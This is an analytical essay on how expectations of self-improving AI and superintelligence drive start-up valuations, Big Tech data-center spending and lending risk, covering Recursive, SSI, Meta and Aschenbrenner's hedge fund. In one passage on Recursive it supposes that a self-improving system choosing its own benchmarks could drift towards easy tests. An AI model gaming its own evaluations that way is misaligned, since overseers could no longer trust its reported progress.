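Investors also fear missing the winner. If a fund turns down the one company that succeeds, its results may look much worse than its competitors'. This fear is partly self-justifying, because a lab that many investors want to fund can afford more compute and better researchers, which makes it more likely to win.

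Chip makers also invest because the start-ups are their customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $5 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $4 billion of it on chips that cost $1 billion to make. The chip maker has then spent a net $2 billion in cash on shares priced at $5 billion. This is a bargain only if it could not have sold the chips to somebody else. If chips are scarce, it has given up another sale, so the shares cost it nearly the full price.

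Nvidia and AMD both backed Thinking Machines in 2025, according to Parameter. Its $10 billion figure for the company's valuation probably excludes the new money. Nvidia later made a further "significant investment" in Thinking Machines, which plans to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. A chip maker can find such a deal worthwhile without having any view on superintelligence.

### Recursive Superintelligence

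Recursive Superintelligence, usually called Recursive, put self-improvement at the center of its pitch. When it announced itself in May 2026, it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It had fewer than 30 employees and no released product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026). The valuation comes to more than $150 million per employee. GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, led the round with the venture firm Greycroft, and Nvidia and AMD took part.

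Richard Socher, the chief executive, was chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and founded the AI search company You.com. His seven co-founders include Alexey Dosovitskiy, who co-invented a widely used design for computer vision, and Jeff Clune, who has studied open-ended algorithms (programs that keep producing new and different solutions, somewhat as evolution does) since before large language models existed. Amplify Partners, another investor, explained its decision in *Announcing our investment in Recursive Super Intelligence*, which is mostly about the founders' careers.

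GV gave a fuller argument in *Recursive Superintelligence*, which sums up the company's thesis as "AI is code, and now AI can code". GV argues that once these two facts connect, the self-improvement loop can be closed.

GV's slogan "AI is code" is only partly true, and it leaves out training, the most expensive part of the self-improvement loop. Programmers write the code that trains a model, but the model itself consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts using huge amounts of data. An AI can rewrite the training code in minutes, but to find out whether the change helped, it has to train a model, which takes chips and time.

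The premise that "AI can code" has much better support, such as Anthropic's figures on its own code. But every competitor can also use AI to code, so this premise gives no reason to prefer Recursive to a larger lab.

The step from these premises to a closed loop is the hardest to defend. GV says the system will identify its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own codebase. Writing the benchmarks may be the most difficult of these, because a system that chooses its own tests can drift towards easy ones. Even a loop that runs without people could eventually stop producing improvements.

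The founders' earlier work is some evidence that part of the loop can work. Clune and four of Recursive's employees co-wrote a paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own code, tests each new version and keeps an archive of the results. According to the paper's summary, which Amplify Partners include in their post, the agent raised its score on a test of real software problems from 20% to 50%. Its changes included better editing tools and a way to review its own work. The agent improved only the software around a language model that people had trained, which is a much smaller task than training a better model.

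GV also appeals to biology. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence can be far more efficient than today's AI. This is a good argument that better designs are possible, but it doesn't show that an AI will find them, or when. Evolution is an awkward precedent for a venture fund, since it took hundreds of millions of years. (GV's post puts it at "millennia".)

GV expects Recursive to start with AI research, aiming for the capability of "50,000 PhDs", and then apply the system to drugs, batteries and fusion. Much of the promised value would come from these applications. In a later paper, Clune and colleagues point out that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself, because that is a coding task, but that getting better at tasks in other fields doesn't generally have this effect. They built a system meant to get around the problem, and report that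 some of its improvements carried over between fields. Even so, a program can test a change to a small AI model in minutes, while a drug trial takes years.

### What would make the investment pay

None of GV's premises explains why Recursive would succeed before companies with far more money. Amplify Partners do offer a reason, arguing that the main labs train agents on problems people have already specified and have not systematically pursued research on agents that pose their own questions. This could be right, but those labs are also working on automated research. Google DeepMind has built a coding agent, AlphaEvolve, to discover algorithms, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI is already dramatically speeding up progress at the frontier. If he is right, the self-improvement scenario is more likely than most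 investors had assumed, but Recursive is less likely to get there first.

The earlier illustration gave the scenario a 5% chance and a value of $20 trillion in today's money. If Recursive were worthless in every other future, its shareholders would need to expect about 0.5% of that $20 trillion in this scenario to justify $4.65 billion. A 1 in 65 chance of being the company whose owners receive 30% of the money would be enough.

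That calculation leaves out dilution. If later rounds reduce today's shareholders to a fifth of their present stake, the required chance rises to about 1 in 13. That is high for a company with 30 employees when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are trying to automate their own research.

But the investment could pay off without an intelligence explosion. A larger company might buy the team, or Recursive might sell a useful tool for AI research. Early investors might also sell their shares to later ones who believe more strongly that an intelligence explosion is coming. For investors who bought at the May price to make ten times their money, Recursive would need to be worth $46.5 billion, assuming no further dilution. In 2025 and 2026 investors valued several AI companies well above that, though none of them had completely automated its research.

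Alphabet owns both GV and Google DeepMind, so it is also protected against some of the risk. It stands to profit through DeepMind if a large lab automates AI research first, and through GV's stake in Recursive if a small one does.

### What Recursive has shown

Recursive had planned to publicly launch a "Level 1" autonomous training system in mid-2026. That summer, it published *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which reports results from an automated research system on three benchmarks.

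On NanoChat, the task is to train a small language model as well as possible on a small compute budget. The score measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The system reduced the record from 0.9372 to 0.9109, which is equivalent to reaching the old record's quality 1.3 times as fast. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where the goal is to train a small model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, the system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. It also wrote faster versions of 235 small programs that run on Nvidia's chips, closing 18% of the gap between the previous best average score and an estimate of the best possible.

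These are real improvements on problems that many people had worked on. In a July 1 talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) said the NanoChat result took a little more than a day or two. He said the system had tuned settings and also found new ways to feed short sequences of text into the model.

He also told the audience that the work was "not actual RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. By his definition, RSI requires an AI to recognize its own shortcomings, have access to everything involved in making it, and use this to update the whole system in its next version. Recursive's system had instead improved other, much smaller models. To support the claim it raised money on, the company would still need to show its system building a better successor.

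It's also unclear whether the gains would carry over to a large model. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 frontier models worked on a related speedrun, some for up to eight days. The company was not strongly convinced that methods found this way would scale up or be used in real training. The experiment also shows that models anyone can pay to use are now attempting the same kind of research.

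In late July Recursive signed a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run its research on Amazon's cloud. If it pays the full sum in cash, the agreement will use 63% of what it raised in May. Amazon has its own reason to like the thesis, because self-improving AI, an executive says in the company's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), "creates a compounding demand for compute". The announcement still gave Recursive's valuation as $4.65 billion.

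Recursive's home page promises to prioritize safety, but its pitch contains little of the alarm that first made the idea of self-improving AI famous. In his July talk, Socher quoted approvingly from a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen argues that technology can solve any material problem. The headline of *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva* (Bejerano, 2026) quotes Socher as saying there is no path by which AI ends humanity. A founder can therefore raise money on the prospect of an intelligence explosion while rejecting the warning that usually accompanies it.

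### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever made safety part of his pitch. He had helped remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, but Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. The company said that safe superintelligence was its only goal and only product, and that it would release nothing before achieving it, so that short-term commercial pressure could not distract it.

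Investors normally treat the lack of a product as a weakness, but SSI could present it as a safety measure. The promise also helped SSI recruit researchers who disliked working to product deadlines. And it addressed a problem for shareholders, who could not easily profit from a superintelligence that nobody could control. If SSI's safety research worked, the best outcome would be more likely, and shareholders would be better able to profit from it.

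SSI raised money quickly on these terms. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, dates SSI's first round, $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, to September 2024. A round of about $2 billion followed in 2025, at a $32 billion valuation. The valuation had risen more than sixfold in well under a year, and outsiders had seen no research that could explain the increase. The data company PitchBook put SSI's total fundraising before July 2026 at $7 billion. If that count is right, SSI raised more than half of the money without announcing it.

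These investors were probably not all paying for safety. The first round included Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen has publicly dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity. His firm also led the round for Thinking Machines, which made no comparable promise. Sutskever's record is a simpler explanation for their investment. He helped create AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the deep learning boom, and then led research at OpenAI as it developed its GPT models.

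In July 2026 SSI announced a "substantial" investment from Nvidia that would increase SSI's compute tenfold within 12 months. Neither company disclosed the amount, though press reports put it at about $5 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, points out that SSI still had no product, revenue or plans to sell anything soon. Nvidia's announcement used the language of AI safety, describing the goal as a "powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", where "aligned" means that it reliably does what people intend.

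Nvidia said it invested after getting rare access to SSI's research. Few outside investors can have seen as much, so its decision is better evidence than the earlier rounds. But Nvidia also wanted a customer. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips (余, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*), and the deal moved it to Nvidia's.

SSI's promise to release nothing before superintelligence has weakened. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually. By late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that an investor expected SSI's first model within days. The model was rumored to keep learning after training, and Globes found it "not at all certain" that SSI had made AI safer. Some investors were also thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, the kind of pressure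 SSI had promised to avoid.

### Companies that raised similar sums without self-improvement

Several companies that left self-improvement out of their pitch did not find it harder to raise money, which suggests that investors were not paying mainly for self-improvement.

| Company | Date | Raised | Valuation | Stated thesis | Product when it raised | Self-improvement in the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
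| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Build safe superintelligence directly | None | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | The same | None | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mid-2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | AI that people can customize | None | No |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | About $1 billion | About $4.5 billion | AI that learns how the physical world works | None | No |
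| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | About $1.1 billion | About $5.1 billion | AI that learns from its own experience | None | Only loosely |
| Recursive | May 2026 | $650 million | $4.65 billion | AI that automates AI research | None | Yes |

Parsers VC's *Recursive Superintelligence Ignites AI Race with $650M Funding* groups AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence with Recursive as companies pursuing similar goals, but their theses are quite different. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs because he thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI. He has also long been skeptical of a sudden intelligence explosion. David Silver, who founded Ineffable Intelligence, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. His new company relies on reinforcement learning, in which an AI improves itself, in a sense, through trial and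 error but does not design its successor.

The two highest valuations in the table, for SSI in 2025 and Thinking Machines, went to companies that did not invoke self-improvement. This weakens the claim that the self-improvement narrative attracted the investment. All these companies have at least one founder with an exceptional research record. Still, the valuations don't rule out a broader claim that investors paid for the chance to own part of a superintelligence and didn't much care how the company planned to build it.

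Socher's company You.com had a product and paying customers when it raised $100 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in September 2025. Eight months later, his start-up Recursive had neither but was valued at three times as much. The promise of self-improvement may explain the difference, but so may Recursive's seven other prominent founders and a rising market.

Other founders evidently think the pitch works. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) reports that two researchers who had left Anthropic after barely a year raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation for Mirendil, which plans to sell self-improving AI research to everyone. In December, Discovery Loop, whose chief executive is the longtime Google engineer Jeff Dean, announced a $1.2 billion first round. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that the company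 has 43 people and has run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" since August. Dean could probably have raised a lot of money for almost any AI company, so the size of the round is poor evidence of how much investors valued the loops.

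## How the scenario was used to justify data center spending

Established technology companies spend far more on data centers than even the largest start-up rounds raise. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has argued more explicitly than most that superintelligence is a reason to spend early. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, he wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and said that Meta had the resources to build the massive infrastructure that superintelligence would require. He gave no example, so he may have meant only that AI was helping Meta's engineers.

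Two months later, a podcast host asked Zuckerberg about an AI bubble. Lazarus (2025) reports in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* that he thought a collapse was "definitely a possibility". He said that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. If superintelligence became possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, he argued, the company would be unprepared for what he expected to be the most important technology in history.

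### The overbuilding argument

Zuckerberg gave shareholders a fuller version that October, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in seven or more, so he wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" and be ready for the most optimistic cases. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra computers to improve its recommendations and advertising. It could also sell capacity to other companies, which he said were asking for it almost every week. In the very worst case, Meta would have built a couple of years too early, and would take "some loss and depreciation" and slow construction until it was using the capacity it already had.

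The argument depends on underinvesting costing a company far more than overinvesting. The illustrative figures below show how a company's value would change if it spent an extra $200 billion on data centers now or if it waited.

| Change in value, in billions of dollars | Superintelligence comes soon | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | +800 | −50 |
| Wait | −200 | 0 |

If superintelligence comes soon, a company that builds gains $800 billion after costs, while one that waits loses $200 billion because rivals take its customers. Building is therefore $1 trillion better than waiting, the value of an extra five percentage points of the $20 trillion in the earlier illustration. If superintelligence does not come soon, the company that builds uses or sells three quarters of what it bought and loses $50 billion.

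Let p be the probability that superintelligence comes soon. Building is worthwhile if p × 1,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 50, which is true when p is above 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. So someone who thinks superintelligence is quite unlikely to come soon can still want to build for it.

The $1 trillion is the least certain number here and is easy to overestimate. It should include only what the *extra* capacity adds, and a company that already owns a lot of chips might do nearly as well without more. If several companies each add $200 billion of data centers, none of them gets much of a lead, and if this cuts the advantage of building to $200 billion, p has to exceed 20%. But a company also loses more by waiting when its rivals are building, which could lead the whole industry to overbuild.

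The table also leaves out what a company might gain by waiting. In a year it would have better chips to choose from and more evidence about how fast AI was improving. But a large data center takes years to build, so a company that waits for clear evidence may start too late.

### When chips lose value or the money is borrowed

Zuckerberg compared the AI build-out to railroads and the dot-com boom, in which companies failed but left valuable assets behind. The comparison fits some parts of a data center better than others. A railroad can carry trains for many decades, and a building with a good grid connection should also stay useful for a long time. Chips lose value much faster because better ones keep arriving.

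Suppose $120 billion of the $200 billion goes on chips and the rest on buildings and power equipment that keep their value. If the company builds two years too early and chips lose half their value each year, the chips are worth $30 billion by the time it needs them. The company has lost $90 billion instead of $50 billion, so p has to be above 8%.

Selling the spare capacity may not help much. A company would want to sell if superintelligence was late and demand was disappointing, but its competitors would probably be trying to sell then too. If it recovered only a quarter of what it spent, it would lose $150 billion.

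Borrowing adds interest, which the company owes whether or not superintelligence arrives. At 6% a year, borrowing $200 billion costs $36 billion over three years. A company that spends its own cash gives up what that cash could have earned elsewhere, but nobody can demand it back. The repayment date can cost the company more than the interest. If a loan comes due during a glut, the company may have to sell new shares or a good business at a poor price. The last row of the next table includes an assumed additional cost of $200 billion for this.

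| Assumptions (billions of dollars) | Advantage of building if superintelligence comes soon | Loss if it does not | Building pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company recovers three quarters of its money | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Chips lose half their value each year for two years | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| Glut, company recovers a quarter | 1,000 | 150 | 13% |
| Glut, with borrowed money | 964 | 186 | 16% |
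| Glut, borrowed money and forced sales | 964 | 386 | 29% |

A 29% chance of superintelligence within a few years is a much stronger belief than a 5% chance. A borrower who is right about superintelligence can still go bankrupt before it arrives.

When Zuckerberg made the argument in 2025, Meta could absorb a mistake fairly easily. It had $44.4 billion in cash and securities and $28.8 billion of debt, and he said on the podcast that Meta's survival did not depend on AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money. He also listed excessive debt among the causes of past bubbles. Meta's long-term debt was $83.66 billion by the end of June 2026, according to its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026). The company is still very profitable, but it is somewhat less able to absorb a mistake than it was in 2025.

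### Son's superintelligence and Altman's shortage

Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, talks about superintelligence more than Zuckerberg does. In June 2025, he told shareholders that he wanted SoftBank to become "the organiser of the industry in the artificial super intelligence era" within ten years. According to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025), he compared this role to that of technology platforms that benefit from a winner-takes-all market.

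In *CEO Message*, Son (2026) says the challenge of his seventies is to bring superintelligence to life. He likens AI models, chips, data centers and robots to the four corners of an Othello board, which can quickly turn a game in a player's favor. SoftBank has announced a 10-gigawatt data center site in Ohio and 5 gigawatts of data centers in France. One gigawatt is enough to power nearly a million homes.

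Son doesn't weigh the cost of building too much, because he rejects the idea that there might be a bubble. At SoftBank's annual meeting in June 2026, he called such talk "an insult to AI", according to DealStreetAsia's *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'* (2026). In his written message to shareholders, he argues that anyone who could travel back to the early internet would invest in Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But a time traveler would know which companies survived, while investors at the time didn't and also bought shares in companies that failed.

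Son's financial target is modest for someone who expects superintelligence. He wants the value of SoftBank's holdings, after subtracting debt, to rise from ¥74 trillion to ¥1 quadrillion (about $6 trillion) by 2042. That is about 18% a year, slower than the previous 16 years, when by his own figures the holdings grew 25-fold, or about 22% a year. If SoftBank owned part of an intelligence explosion, its holdings ought to grow faster than that. He may be cautious about what to promise, but the target doesn't seem to be based on a forecast of accelerating progress.

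Altman's case for data centers is mostly about customers. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, at the White House. Fortune (2025) reported that by September they had planned nearly 7 gigawatts at a cost of more than $400 billion over three years, or at least $57 billion per gigawatt. At that price, SoftBank's Ohio site would cost about $570 billion, more than twice SoftBank's market value in June 2026, so others would have to supply most of the money.

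In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, which would cost about $3 trillion a year at Stargate's prices. He speculated that with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI might find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that if compute were scarce, people would have to choose between the two. He also called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". The post doesn't mention superintelligence or AI that improves itself.

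In a November 2025 statement quoted by the technology site CIOL, Altman wrote that OpenAI was not expanding more gradually because the risk of having too little computing power was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much". He also pointed to shortages that were already forcing OpenAI and its competitors to limit their products and delay new features (Malay Mail, 2025).

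Like Zuckerberg, Altman thinks building too little is the more expensive mistake, but he also thinks it is the more *likely* one. His argument requires a shortage to be more probable than a glut, whereas Zuckerberg's can work with a p of 5%. Altman's argument is easier to test, because a company can count the customers it turns away. Quartz reported that he had said in September that people would get burned by overinvesting and also by underinvesting.

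### What the companies are spending

In October 2026, four large technology companies and SpaceX planned up to $828 billion of capital expenditure for the year. The October figures in the table are from *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and the January figures are from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
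|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | Up to $205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | About $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | Up to $145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| SpaceX | Not listed | Up to $88 billion | Negative |

The first four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier.

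Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in a quarter when its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion. Profit can exceed free cash flow because a company pays for a data center while building it but spreads the cost over several years when it calculates profit. Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121% of the cash from its operations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt. Meta may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026).

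The companies have also committed to large future spending. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg count of commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet's commitments exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta's exceed $800 billion. The total slightly overstates data center spending because it includes other items, such as Amazon's content deals. Each company also reports its commitments differently.

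These commitments weaken Zuckerberg's claim that, at worst, Meta could slow down and grow into what it had built. Data center leases that have not started make up just under half of Meta's total. Meta can stop signing new leases, but would probably have to pay a good deal to get out of the ones it has already signed.

### Customer demand as the rival explanation

A simpler explanation for the data center spending is that customers want more computing than the companies can supply. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports growth consistent with such a shortage. According to *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian told analysts that demand from AI labs, financial firms and other businesses was extraordinary. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5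 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to outside suppliers delivering capacity late, so the cut is not a sign of weak demand.

OpenAI also cites demand. Its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April that the company had already secured the 10 gigawatts it had promised by 2029, and said that accelerating demand required more. In a memo quoted in Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI told investors that "compute is now a product constraint" and estimated that it had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to Anthropic's 1.4. More compute would also help a lab automate its research, but the quoted parts of the memo are about serving customers and improving products. Altman and OpenAI have talked about self-improvement elsewhere but have mostly left it out of their case for data centers.

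On a single call, Meta justified its spending to shareholders by citing both its existing business and its future AI projects. Zuckerberg said that Meta was running its apps and advertising in a "compute-starved state" and that more computing power there would be profitable. He also said that Meta was diverting a lot of its resources to future projects. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said that the needs of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research group, were growing the most in the 2026 budget. Part of the shortage in Meta's ordinary business therefore came from its bet on superintelligence, so that part isn't separate evidence of demand.

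The same is true of cloud companies, though less strongly. AI labs are among Google Cloud's customers, and Anthropic has committed to several gigawatts of its capacity. Labs pay for some of their compute with money from investors, who may have invested because they expected AI to improve itself. If so, Google can truthfully report customer demand that depends partly on other people's belief in an intelligence explosion. By 2026, however, Anthropic was also earning tens of billions of dollars from businesses that used Claude, mostly for help with their work.

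Executives also give different audiences different reasons for the spending. In the summer of 2025, Meta was offering researchers millions of dollars to join its new lab, and a letter about superintelligence was a good way to recruit them. The first analyst on the October call asked what return Meta would get on its capital expenditure, and Li answered with advertising results. But Zuckerberg had opened that call with the superintelligence argument, even though the audience would probably have preferred to hear about profits, so it is hard to dismiss the argument as a recruiting pitch.

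Comparing company budgets is a rough way to test whether belief in superintelligence increases spending. Amazon, which rents computing to other companies, plans to spend more than Meta, so a company can have an enormous budget without Zuckerberg's argument. But Meta plans to spend a larger share of its revenue than Alphabet does. If the third-quarter revenue reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) is scaled up to a full year, Meta's 2026 plan comes to as much as 56% of revenue, compared with about 40% for Alphabet. Meta has no cloud business like Google's to explain the difference. Two companies are a very small sample, but the comparison fits the view that belief in superintelligence adds to spending at Meta, while demand explains most of the spending at the cloud companies.

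Ordinary demand may not cover all of the data center spending. According to Quartz, the consultancy Bain estimated in September 2025 that AI companies would need about $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to cover their computing costs, and would fall $800 billion short. AI revenue has grown very quickly since then, so the shortfall may be smaller. If the estimate is roughly right, the companies building data centers are either too optimistic about ordinary customers or counting on something more unusual.

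### The sell-off in the autumn of 2026

Shareholders seemed to judge the spending mainly by ordinary financial standards. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% after its October results, even though cloud revenue had doubled. An investor who held the shares in the expectation of superintelligence should not have cared much about a cash shortfall of $9.1 billion in one quarter. But Alphabet had also missed analysts' forecasts for both revenue and profit, so the shortfall can't explain the whole fall.

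On October 30 the Nasdaq fell 2.9%, and companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to AI spending and partly to a weak forecast from the chip maker Intel. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite dropped another 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record. Investors may have become less confident about superintelligence, but they had plenty of other reasons to sell, including the companies' growing need to borrow. *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confidence* (Gibson, 2026) cites the research firm GlobalData's view that the returns on the spending remain uncertain.

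### Why lenders should judge the scenario differently

A lender gains nothing beyond repayment with interest, so it cares about the chance of a glut in which the borrower can't pay. Suppose a lender could earn 4% safely and would recover $40 of every $100 in a glut. It should charge about 7.4% for a one-year loan if the chance of a glut is 5%, and about 11.1% if the chance is 10%. Doubling the prize for inventing superintelligence wouldn't change either rate.

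If superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving, a data center that could repay its debt only in that case would have to promise lenders $1,040 for every $100 it borrowed to match a safe return of 4%. No ordinary loan has such terms. When Alphabet sells $28.7 billion of notes, the buyers are presumably relying on its search, advertising and cloud businesses.

Borrowing can also create a conflict of interest between shareholders and lenders. In the earlier table, debt made building less attractive because the company had to repay all of it. Suppose instead that the company puts $40 billion into a separate business, which borrows the other $160 billion, and that lenders have no claim on the parent company. If there is a glut, the data centers sell for $50 billion, all of which goes to the lenders. The lenders lose $110 billion and the shareholders lose $40 billion. Ignoring interest, building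 now is worthwhile for the shareholders if p is above about 4%, even though p must be above 13% for the project as a whole to be worthwhile.

An intelligence explosion could hurt some lenders. If AI quickly designed much better chips, older chips used as loan collateral would lose most of their value. If one lab won the whole market, its lenders would be repaid with interest, but its rivals' lenders might recover very little. A lender who financed every lab equally would share in the losses without getting any of the winner's extra profit.

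The losses might also spread beyond the lenders. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Fortune that heavy borrowing by technology companies could make it more expensive for other businesses to raise money, and that a downturn among technology companies could damage the wider economy. In November 2025 an OpenAI executive suggested that the government might help finance the technology. Altman rejected federal guarantees a day later, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025), and wrote that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. A guarantee could have let lenders finance data centers with little worry about a glut, because taxpayers would have covered the loss.

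## Situational Awareness, the essay and the hedge fund

An investor who expects technology companies to spend trillions of dollars on data centers can buy shares in the businesses that sell them chips, electricity and buildings, instead of shares in the technology companies themselves. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund to invest in such businesses. A hedge fund is a private fund that can borrow money and bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. He was in his early twenties and had never managed money, but he had written a 165-page essay that predicted an intelligence explosion.

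Aschenbrenner had a background in AI safety. He worked at Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund until FTX collapsed, then joined the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. He disputes this and says he was fired over a memo criticizing the company's security, but OpenAI denies that the memo was the reason. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), in which he wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, could see what was coming. He used the title phrase as a compliment to those people, though AI safety researchers already used it for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which they regard as a danger.

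### From trend lines to power plants

The essay begins with scaling trends. Aschenbrenner estimated that the compute used to train the best models was growing about 3.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms added another 3.2-fold. Together, these give a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. Including further gains from turning chatbots into agents, he predicted a jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high schooler. He argued that another such jump made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The growth in compute is fairly easy to measure, but the date also depends heavily on the comparison to school ages, which is only an analogy.

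He then argued that AGI would automate AI research. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the chapter on the intelligence explosion, he calculated that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading lab, and that they might soon work at ten or more times human speed. He claimed only a tenfold speed-up in progress from this millionfold increase in research effort, but he thought that would fit a decade of better algorithms into a year and probably produce superintelligence.

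That leaves a lot of room for diminishing returns, but a shortage of compute could still undermine the argument. Aschenbrenner called it the most important bottleneck. He replied that automated researchers would learn more from small experiments, and that avoiding bugs and poorly chosen experiments could save three to ten times the compute on most projects. Whitfill and Wu later estimated that there is almost no substitution between researchers and compute at the frontier, which is a serious problem for this reply. Another serious problem is an objection he credits to a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers add so little to progress at the frontier labs if extra researchers are so valuable. Aschenbrenner also granted that the hardest parts of a researcher's job might take longer to automate. He thought this would delay the tenfold speed-up only until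 about 2028, with superintelligence by the end of the decade.

The last step concerns physical supplies. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he extended the trends to 2030.

| Year | Power for the largest training cluster | Annual AI investment worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.1 gigawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
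| 2030 | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

The 2030 cluster alone would need more than a fifth of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner called these calculations rough, but his figure for 2026 looks low, if anything, because five companies planned up to $828 billion of capital expenditure for that year (not all of it for AI).

The investment forecast doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, at least for the first few years. Aschenbrenner expected companies to keep building because each round of spending would earn enough to justify the next. He thought a company like Google or Microsoft could reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue around 2026 with systems that fell short of AGI. So an investor could reject the essay's argument about superintelligence and still make money by acting on its predictions about electric power.

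He ended that chapter with something close to a stock tip, leaving the implications for Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC as an exercise for the reader but hinting that AI was "not even close to fully priced in". In a footnote, he complained that analysts expected Nvidia's 2025 revenue to be perhaps $120 billion to $130 billion, when he thought it would obviously exceed $200 billion. Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2026 was about $216 billion.

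### The backers and the hundredfold return

Aschenbrenner's investment firm was older than the essay. kiankyars (2026), a blogger who reconstructed the fund's history from public filings, dates its legal entity to May 6, 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described him that June as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. The essay was therefore useful as a pitch for the firm from the day it appeared, though he did little to hide this.

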